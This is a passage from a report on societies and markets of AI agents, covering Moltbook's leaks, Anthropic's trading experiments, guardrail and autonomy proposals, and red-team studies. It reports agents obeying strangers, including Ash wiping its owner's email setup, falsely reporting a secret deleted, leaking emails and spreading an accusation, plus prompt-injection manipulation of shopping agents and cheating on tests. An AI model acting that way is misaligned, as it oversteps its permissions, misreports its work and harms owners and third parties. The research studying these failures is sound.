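Every token post contained the same kind of machine-readable code, and Feng and colleagues could identify the posts almost perfectly with a simple text search. The operator could easily have used a filter to keep them in communities devoted to tokens, which would have preserved both the token scheme and everyone else's conversations. A filter for risky instructions would be much harder to build, because the same words can appear in good advice.

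### Leaked secrets and an open database

Some harm came from what agents posted. Brach and colleagues found passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets on the public site. An agent could make this mistake without influence from other agents, so it is not an emergent behaviour. A guardrail that scans posts for these secrets before publication would protect owners and barely restrict conversation.

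The forum could also affect outsiders if developers train new models on its posts. Brach and colleagues trained a small model on the posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19%. But training on the same amount of Reddit text reduced the score to 21%, so the damage was not specific to text written by agents.

The most serious known failure was in the website itself. Schlicht had directed an AI assistant to build Moltbook and said he "didn't write one line of code". Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that the site's public code contained a key that let anyone read and change its whole database. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An outsider could use a token to take over an agent and post under its name.

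The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Those owners bore most of the risk. The database held about twice as many email addresses as owners, so some addresses may have belonged to people who had no agent on the site.

Ordinary access controls on the database would have prevented all of this without taking any freedom from the agents. None of it required agents to interact, and restricting what they could say, remember or do would not have prevented it. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz. Replacing the tokens made the old ones useless, but any email addresses or messages already copied would remain exposed.

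## Markets in which agents trade for people

Moltbook exposed agents' owners to losses because the website was insecure. In a market, an owner can lose money even when the website works and every agent obeys the rules, because the other side's agent bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured such losses in a market for second-hand goods.

### A week of second-hand trading

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let agents running on Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought or sold.

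The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language with no set format. Once trading began, their owners did not approve deals or give advice.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. Because the agents could converse freely, they could make deals that a form for price and quantity would have excluded. For example, one agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and another accepted. But an agent in that conversation also claimed to have been busy moving house, and a different agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

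Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

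### What a stronger model was worth

The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per owner | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

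The average price was about $20, so each price gap was roughly an eighth of the average. If the two gaps can be added together, an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus.

Some of Anthropic's other comparisons make the gap look larger. In only one case, though a striking one, a broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 gap for the same item, probably because the two pairings traded different goods. Anthropic also warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate how much better they bargained.

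*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discovering value from capturing it. The extra $27 for the bike was pure capture, because it came from the buyer. An additional deal can leave both sides better off, so some of Opus's advantage may have been discovery. However, some of its extra deals may have replaced ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

Stronger models have also had an advantage outside this office. Anthropic notes that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents haggled over real consumer products, reached similar findings on model size. Yale researchers have since analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement did not name the models or the winner.

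### Whether the losers noticed

After trading ended, Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

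The evidence that owners did not notice the price gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the 5% level. People were also ranking everything their agent had bought and sold, so someone could reasonably prefer overpaying by $3 for a lamp they wanted to getting a bargain on one they didn't want.

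Still, these participants could compare four sets of results, whereas an ordinary owner would see only one. The bike's owner would know that it sold for $38 but not that another agent could have sold it for $65.

### Better instructions or a better model

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also initially asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for the asking price, the gain was about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers. That estimate is uncertain by about $4 either way, so bargaining hard could still have saved buyers as much as using Opus did. Participants chose their own instructions, and those who chose aggressive ones may have differed in other ways.

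Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel published in September 2026, provides better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A person whose agent runs on a weaker model therefore probably cannot make up the difference by telling it to haggle harder.

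Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributes most of the market's shortfall to what agents did not know about their owners. A longer interview might therefore help an owner more than a tougher negotiator would, though it would take a few more minutes.

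### How a small gap becomes a large transfer

In the invented vegetable market, suppose a farm would accept $18 for a crate of tomatoes and ten restaurants would each pay up to $22. When both sides have equally good agents, the price averages $20. If the restaurants switch to a stronger model, the average falls to $19.50. This 2.5% gap is much smaller than the one in Project Deal.

| | Crates per week | Transfer per week | Transfer per year |
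|---|---|---|---|
| One restaurant gains | 40 | $20 | $1,040 |
| The farm loses | 400 | $200 | $10,400 |

At the old price, the farm sold $416,000 worth of tomatoes a year. If 5% of that, or $20,800, was profit, the 50-cent gap cuts the profit in half. The restaurants buy the same tomatoes as before, and both sides were willing to accept every price. Hammond and colleagues' three kinds of failure do not cover this case, because the agents neither miscoordinated nor colluded, and any price better for the farm would have been worse for a restaurant.

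The farm might not even know that its agent was at fault, because prices also vary with the weather and the season. If prices have a standard deviation of σ, an owner who knows the fair average needs roughly

n = (2σ / g)²

trades to tell a gap of g from bad luck. With σ at $2 and g at $0.50, that is 64 trades. If each restaurant places one order a week, the farm needs more than six weeks of orders, and it would still have to find out the fair average. Owners in Project Deal's real market took part in only about five deals each.

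The cost of a stronger agent can widen the gap between large and small traders. If the better model costs $500 a year, a restaurant that buys 40 crates a week saves $540 after paying for it, but a café that buys ten saves only $260 before the fee and would lose money by upgrading. The farm also has good reason to upgrade. If that returns the price to $20, the farm and the restaurants have each paid $500 to trade at the same price as before, and only the model's developer has gained.

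The transfer also depends on how much room there is to bargain. A farm with other buyers willing to pay $20 can turn down $19.50, so the risk is greatest for owners who have few alternatives or do not know about them.

### Fast offers and persuasive sellers

An agent can also lose its owner's money before any haggling starts. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for competing businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with tactics ranging from fake credentials to instructions hidden in messages. Some models resisted, while others sent all their payments to the manipulative business.

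Those models are now more than a year old. But whatever model the agents use, the market could remedy the first-offer bias simply by collecting offers and delivering them together, say every ten minutes. Customers would wait up to ten minutes longer, and businesses would have to compete on something other than speed.

Manipulation is harder to block because sellers can always find new wording. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes from shopping experiments that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". People can also exploit selling agents. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

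### Guardrails that researchers have tested

One guardrail is to limit what agents know about each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by changing only what the prompt revealed about the other side. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

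Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and a seller can supply it for $40. If they know only how the traders rank, they might bid $65 and ask for $55, and trade at $60. If each knows the other's exact figure, the buyer might bid $45 and the seller ask for $75, each hoping to take most of the $40 gain. They then fail to trade and lose all of it. When Erdogan and colleagues revealed exact values in place of rankings, the share of possible gains that agents achieved fell from 95% to 64% for Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

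However, secrecy is not always better. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, probably because good exchanges were harder to find. A market operator would therefore have to choose the secrecy rule for particular goods and models, and revise it when owners changed models.

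Allowing more time to bargain is another option. Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly a buyer and a seller divided the gain from a trade as

4 (v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

where v is the item's value to the buyer, c is its cost to the seller and p is the price. An even split scores 1, and a price that gives one side everything scores 0. In the example above, $60 scores 1 and $75 scores 0.44. When both sides knew the exact values, raising the limit from two messages to six increased the average score of Opus 5.5's agreements from 0.24 to 0.92 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. Longer conversations give an agent a chance to object. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its new offer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

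Another idea is to use matched agents, with the same model on both sides. In Project Deal, this removed the gap between people with Opus agents and people with Haiku agents by definition. But it does not guarantee equal shares of the gain. When two Grok 4.7 agents bargained with six messages and exact values, sellers took 99% of the gain if they made the first offer and 17% if the buyer did. An operator would also have to randomise or alternate who makes the first offer, which takes almost no effort.

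Owners might also lose some useful deals if every agent used the weaker model, and small traders would pay for ability they rarely need if every agent used the stronger one. Mediators, which helped in Ng and Shen's barter market, avoid the need to match models because they can serve agents of any strength.

### Proposed guardrails and their costs

Disclosing which model an agent runs on would be quick, but its effect depends on who is told. Traders who know that an agent is weak can seek it out and bargain harder. Telling only the agent's owner avoids this, although a name like "Haiku 4.5" means little to most people. A statement that owners using this model get 12% less for the same goods would be more useful.

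An operator could produce such a statement only by auditing results across the whole market. Anthropic showed that this is possible in Project Deal, where it detected gaps of less than $3 by comparing sales of the same items among 782 deals. An audit would barely slow trading, but it would cover conversations that contain private information, such as the highest price an owner will pay. In the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that a central record protected agents only while its host was honest. Giving every trader a copy of the record would remove the need to trust the host, but it could help sellers collude, since Anthropic found that agents could match prices through a public listings board alone.

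Simple software checks can enforce spending caps and minimum selling prices. A minimum price would have stopped the newspaper's shop from giving away its stock. It could also catch plain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, tried to accept a loss-making offer in 9% of the bargaining games in which it knew nothing about the other side's value. Project Deal's $100 budgets were a form of cap, though Anthropic did not test different amounts. Caps and minimum prices limit how much an owner can lose, but not how unfairly the agents divide a gain. For example, the farm's tomato sales would always meet a minimum price of $18.

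Human confirmation would have caught the second snowboard but probably not the $38 bike, since its owner had no reason to expect $65. Project Deal's 186 deals would have required 372 approvals, about five per owner over the week, which is not much work. Delay is a bigger problem, because a buyer may find something else while the seller is asleep. Asking for approval only above $50, say, would avoid most of that delay, since half of the items sold for $12 or less.

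An owner who approves only the final deal also can't stop the agent from revealing private information during the negotiation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a rule from Meta that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three things: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to change something outside the conversation. A trading agent normally has all three, because it knows its owner's price limit, reads strangers' messages and spends money. An owner could instead give the limit to a separate program that only accepts or rejects finished deals. The agent could not leak the limit because it would not know it, but it would waste time negotiating deals that the program rejected.

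Other proposals aim at fairness more directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. Equal budgets alone would not be enough, since every owner in Project Deal had the same $100 and the gap still appeared. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A model trained to show that restraint would protect owners with weaker agents, but its own user would get less than the model could have won, and might switch to a developer whose agents were not trained this way.

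Owners cannot learn from any of these measures where to complain. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. The farm could not point to a single unfair sale. Its best evidence would be the average across thousands of crates, which perhaps only the market's operator could calculate.

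## Proposals for how much independence agents should have

Spending caps, audits and disclosure rules each deal with one way a market can go wrong. Several groups of researchers have asked more broadly how much independence agents should have. Their answers range from never building the most autonomous agents to building simulated societies whose behaviour nobody can predict.

### Keeping people in control

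*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. The examples below use the invented vegetable market.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises the day's tomato prices |
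| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Passes a message to the orders or complaints program |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Told to order tomatoes, chooses the farm and quantity |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Keeps ordering until the kitchen has what it needs |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program to trade on a second market |

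Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports to see how moving agents up this scale affects 14 values. The risks to privacy, safety and security grow at each step. For efficiency and helpfulness, the benefits grow along with the risks. They found no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy, and concluded that people should always be able to override an agent. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

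Rising risk does not by itself show where to stop, since the benefits could rise faster. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the last step, to full autonomy, adds no benefit, and that claim depends on what counts as full autonomy. The paper's table counts any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous. The agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws did this when they built their own tools, which was clearly useful. Elsewhere the paper limits full autonomy to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". That definition makes the ban much easier to defend but does not specify what the constraints should be.

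The scale also doesn't measure who an agent can contact, what it remembers or what it can affect outside the system. A multi-step agent with a bank account could do more damage than a fully autonomous one on an isolated computer.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) sets a different limit. It opposes full autonomy, in which a system can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable model can run with little autonomy. It proposes certificates that state an agent's level of autonomy. A market operator could use these certificates to decide which agents to admit, but they would not show how the agents behave together.

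### Designing the market around the agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be planned or arise by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. The researchers expect an accidental and highly permeable economy by default, which is much the same as agents joining the human one. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse.

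The paper acknowledges that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and businesses to produce anything of value. The main design setting is therefore permeability, or how freely the agent economy interacts with the human one. For example, agents could trade in their own currency, and limits on exchanging it for ordinary money would slow the spread of a crash.

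*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to plan ahead. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. People might not notice when such a group became generally capable. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

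Several of the market rules address problems that have already appeared in experiments:

- **Identity.** Every agent, including one created by another agent, has a digital identity tied to a verified legal owner.
- **Bonds.** An agent deposits money before taking on a risky task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Unlike a fine, a bond cannot go unpaid, but it ties up money that small owners may not have.
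- **Taxes.** Agents pay a tiny fee for each interaction and larger fees for actions that burden others.
- **Circuit breakers.** The market automatically slows or pauses activity when warning signs appear, such as a sudden rise in transactions. The response can target one agent or stop all non-essential activity.
- **Capability caps.** The market isolates agents that suddenly become much more successful at tests, take too much computing power or create new agents too quickly.

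The interaction fee could work well to discourage wasteful competition. In Anthropic's experiment with limited bandwidth, agents made about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. At a hundredth of a cent per request, those requests would have cost about $2 per job, while an agent that asked once would have paid almost nothing.

Other taxes could discourage useful behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents a high fee for adding information that is, say, 95% redundant to a shared database. But in one of Vaid's experiments, a second warning about a faulty test stopped most of the cheating that remained after the first. A fee on redundant messages might have prevented it from being sent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable, so the fee would have to vary with the setting.

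Capability caps probably hinder emergent behaviour the most, because a sudden jump in success could be the start of either a dangerous group or a useful discovery. A short pause for inspection would hinder it less than a permanent limit.

### How many decisions people can check

Tomašev and colleagues call the central difficulty the "leakage problem", meaning that any channel that lets agents do something valuable outside the market can also let them cause harm there. They want people to check agents' outputs before those outputs affect the real world, but warn that agents could produce too many for anyone to check.

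Suppose 10,000 agents each propose one outside action an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check each action. Checking every action would require about 333 people on duty at all times. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automating most of this work. Automated monitors would flag problems, a second automated layer could freeze accounts, and people would review only the hardest cases. If one action in 1,000 reached a person, the human checks would take 20 minutes an hour.

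But people would then see only what the monitors flagged. In Emergence World's mixed town, an audit confirmed fewer than half of one classifier's flags for deception. Mitchell and colleagues ask for meaningful human oversight, which a person who reviews a thousandth of the decisions probably does not provide. An operator can keep closer control by allowing fewer actions, but would lose much of what the market was supposed to produce.

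### The case for open-ended worlds

Most simulations give agents fixed tasks in a closed world and score them on a few measures. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that these simulations leave out much of what makes a society worth studying, such as coalitions forming, institutions failing and values shifting. In real societies, people change their surroundings, which then change them, a loop Chen and colleagues call co-evolution.

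Some researchers want the environment to change along with the agents, and the agents to invent new tasks, ways of communicating and values. Unpredictability would be a design goal, and researchers would judge a simulation partly by whether it produced something they had not expected.

This is mainly an argument about what researchers can learn from simulations. A game that rewards agents only for matching names cannot show how they would rewrite its rules. But the paper reviews other people's systems and does not compare a fixed world with an open-ended one. Its claim that fixed worlds stifle emergence is too strong, because naming-game agents formed conventions under very strict rules, while Moltbook's much freer agents showed little sign of learning from one another.

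A changing world may not be enough to make agents adapt either. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents with memory in charge of a simulated economy based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The 91 runs lasted up to 26 simulated weeks. When tourist demand rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, because 1.5 times as many businesses traded and each earned about three times as much. However, wages barely moved, and although the agents could set prices and had a strong reason to raise them, they changed the prices of only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items, or about 12.

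Chen and colleagues include some guardrails in their research plan, such as continuous safety monitoring and fairness audits. But safety monitoring requires some definition of harm, and harm is harder to define in advance if agents are free to invent their own values.

### Why isolated societies are said to become unsafe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* claims that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. If so, the natural compromise of letting agents develop freely in a sealed world, where they cannot hurt anyone, would not stay safe.

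The paper treats each agent as a probability distribution over every text it could produce. Human safety standards are another distribution, π*, which gives almost all its probability to acceptable texts. If Pₜ(z) is the probability that the society produces text z in round t, its distance from those standards is

D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions match. It grows when the society neglects texts that the standards favour.

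Self-evolution means that agents repeatedly train on N texts drawn from their own combined output, which they may filter by their own criteria. Isolation means that human standards can affect the society's next state only through its present one. The argument then has four steps:

1. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents in round t. Since no new information about human standards enters, the amount the society holds cannot rise: I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).
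2. A finite sample can miss rare texts. If the society produces an acceptable kind of text A with probability p, the sample contains none of it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. If the sample also contains nothing similar to A, training is assumed to weaken A. Its expected probability becomes at most (1 − η)p + r, where η is between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder.
4. As A fades, the society produces either more unacceptable text or a narrower range of acceptable text. Both increase the divergence.

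With 10,000 samples per round, a kind of text that makes up one output in 1,000 is missing from about 0.005% of rounds, while a kind that makes up one in 10,000 is missing from 37%. Agents could therefore lose a rarely needed response, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request, because the sample contains no examples of it.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The first step is weaker than it seems, because information that cannot increase can still stay the same. The inequality is also informative only if there is uncertainty about which standards are right. If π* is one fixed distribution, the mutual information is zero from the start, so the inequality holds trivially.

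The argument depends mainly on its third step, which is an assumption about training. This step implies a decline only if r is smaller than ηp. The theorem also assumes that the society already produces an important kind of acceptable text very rarely, and does not show that every society reaches that point. The paper's corollary is only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards less safety, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

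Chance alone does not necessarily favour harmful text. In the simplest case, there is no filtering and agents exactly reproduce the frequencies in each sample. The share of acceptable text then drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, but its expected value stays the same from round to round. A society that starts with 95% acceptable text therefore has a 95% chance of ending with only acceptable text.

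The definition of safety matters just as much. Suppose human standards give equal weight to two harmless replies. A society that uses one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% has a divergence of 1.61. A society that uses each harmless reply a quarter of the time and produces harmful text the other half has a divergence of 0.69. By this measure, the harmless society is less safe. The theorem is about drifting from the full range of human judgement, which may lead to harm but is not the same as harm.

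### What the experiments add

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* also reports tests of two small closed societies of agents that ran on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, agents set each other questions and trained on the results. In the other, they talked and stored summaries in memory. The agents in both became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of truthfulness.

In the society that trained on questions, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The starting score means the agents were already quite unsafe under attack. The experiment had no comparison group that evolved in the same way with outside correction, so it cannot show that isolation caused the increase. Moltbook, the paper's other example, was not isolated, since owners could tell their agents what to post.

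Later research suggests that self-evolution itself is a problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience. *SEABench* (2026) found that self-evolving agents were considerably more prone to safety failures than matching agents that did not evolve. In the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest this may happen because an agent saves a method that worked in one task and reuses it where it is no longer safe. They describe this as a possible cause of gradual drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed.

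According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it is still an open question whether a society of agents can stay safe without human input. This describes the evidence more fairly than the claim that it is impossible.

The remedies in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* also suggest that the main obstacle is the conflict between changing continuously and keeping one property fixed, rather than isolation. One remedy is to compare the agents periodically with the original model and undo changes that have moved them too far from it. A society of agents could do this with a frozen copy of the model and no new information from people. But the closer the agents have to stay to the copy, the less they can evolve, and a reset may erase useful discoveries as well as harmful habits.

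### What isolation keeps in and out

The proposals seem to disagree about isolation partly because they mean different things by it. Google DeepMind's researchers mainly want to stop harm from spreading outside the system, while *The Devil Behind Moltbook* is about agents that human correction doesn't reach. A market could address both concerns by blocking unapproved payments to the outside while still receiving fresh information and instructions from people.

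That arrangement has its own risks. Incoming web pages can contain what *Virtual Agent Economies* calls "agent traps", content designed to make agents reveal secrets or spend money. The outward barrier can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Still, setting different rules for incoming and outgoing traffic makes more sense than opening or closing the boundary in both directions.

Chen and Badshah object to the fixed tasks inside the boundary. Tasks can be fixed or changing whether or not agents are connected to the internet. On this point, Chen and Badshah do disagree with Google DeepMind, whose *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents register for roles such as "data analyst" and receive only the permissions those roles require. That rule would repeatedly restrict agents that are supposed to invent new roles.

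### Whether operators can steer emergence

Market rules can encourage broad patterns of behaviour without specifying which agent does what. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act, and earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions. The agents gradually developed specialised roles. Operators can also discourage a pattern, as in *Institutional AI*, where large fines reduced collusion between the simulated firms.

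In both systems, the designers could measure what they wanted, either progress on a task or less concentration in a market. An open-ended society, however, is supposed to produce things whose value nobody knows yet. An operator cannot accurately tax unfamiliar harms or reward unfamiliar discoveries, and agents may learn to satisfy whatever measure the operator uses instead. Steering is therefore most realistic when the operator already knows what to measure, which is also when open-endedness is least needed.

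The same rule can also affect different agents differently, as it did when Erdogan and colleagues changed what traders knew about each other. *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which agents hire one another, lets researchers change one rule at a time, for example by revealing which model family a trading partner belongs to or by replacing agents more quickly. Operators will need many such comparisons before they can choose rules with much confidence.

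### Who may set the limits

Mitchell and colleagues describe a choice between human control and control by the system, but the people involved have different interests. A user who gives up control may benefit from the agent's speed while someone else bears the risk. An override button protects that person only if someone has a reason to press it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* points out that no single company can set permeability for the whole economy. Suppose ten operators each gain $5 million by opening their markets to outside payments, and each opening adds $1 million of expected losses to all ten, including the one that opened. Each operator is $4 million better off if it opens, whatever the others do. If all ten open, each gains $5 million but can expect to lose $10 million. They would all do better by staying closed, but only a shared rule would stop them from opening.

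Someone then has to enforce the shared rule. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the enforcement system and use it for their own purposes. They also recommend keeping secret what triggers an intervention, because agents would otherwise stay just below the threshold. However, secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. CoordX, the shared record tested in CoordX World, instead lets every party check the rules for itself. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties, keep only the exact triggers secret, and have an independent auditor review each intervention afterwards.

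*The Devil Behind Moltbook* assumes a single human standard of safety, which avoids the question of whose values should prevail. Chen and Badshah want simulations to reflect many sets of values, which is more realistic but does not settle which values prevail when they conflict. None of these proposals gives outsiders a definite vote or veto.

### Early trials

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. Anthropic's Project Deal came close to a planned, partly permeable economy, but it did not compare different limits on the agents, so it cannot show how permeable such an economy should be.

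Government trials have been more cautious. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a sandbox run with Google in which an agent guided people through social assistance applications. The trial identified human oversight as a common challenge, but the agent was an assistant with a set task, not a market trader. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) measures an agent economy already in use, which avoids the artificiality of a simulation.

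The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, says that a lack of realistic test environments is holding back research on agents with different owners. A useful pilot would run the same market with several degrees of permeability and record both what the agents invented and what went wrong. It would also need to count losses to people outside the market, because the market's transaction records would not show them.

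## Who answers for what an agent does

Counting outsiders' losses leaves open who should pay for them. An agent's owner is the obvious candidate, but an agent with an inbox may also do what strangers ask, meaning people who neither own it nor have authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six live agents in this position.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

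The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory, an email account and access to a shared chat server. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had no limits on which tools they used and could rewrite their own standing instructions.

Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which the agents mostly resisted these attempts. The aim was to show that such failures can happen, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often they do.

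In one case, a researcher told an agent named Ash a secret and then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, asked for confirmation and wiped the email set-up on its machine. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail company's server. Ash's owner, whom nobody had consulted, wrote "You broke my toy" and reinstalled the set-up by hand.

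Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault, without choosing among them: the stranger who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model. They also overstate the damage by calling it the loss of the owner's "entire mail server". Fault is easier to assign in this case than the list makes it seem, because the owner gave the agent control of the machine and bore most of the loss.

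Blame matters more when the loss falls on someone else. Ash also gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, with their senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the stranger. The people who had written to Ash could not see or change its permissions.

In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named man was trying to harm the owner and others, and told Ash to spread the warning. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, but its account there was already suspended. The researcher had used the name of the villain in the Book of Esther, so no living person's reputation suffered. A real victim would have had no connection with the agent, its owner or the person who gave the order.

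Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". One reason is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in the same stream of text, with no reliable way to verify who wrote what. Permissions enforced outside the model therefore protect an owner better than improved instructions can.

The agents did not always comply. Jarvis gave a stranger emails containing its owner's bank details, but later refused repeated requests to change an account number in the stored messages.

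Contact between agents encouraged caution in one case and created a risk in another. Two agents compared notes, realised that the same researcher had made similar suspicious requests to both, and agreed to be more cautious, although nobody had told them to. But Ash, unprompted, passed another agent a set of rules that a stranger could edit. If the second agent had followed a harmful rule, its owner would have faced blame for an instruction from someone they had never dealt with.

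### How AI Village changed its rules

There was less doubt about who was in charge in AI Village, because a single nonprofit, Sage, ran the platform and decided what the agents should do. In this report's terms, Sage is both operator and owner. Since April 2025, it has given agents from several developers their own computers, a group chat and goals such as raising money for charity.

Sage first changed who could influence the agents. Until August 2025, anyone watching could message the group chat. According to the AI Village blog, viewers helped stuck agents but also sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Closing the chat to viewers would therefore have removed the help along with the disruption.

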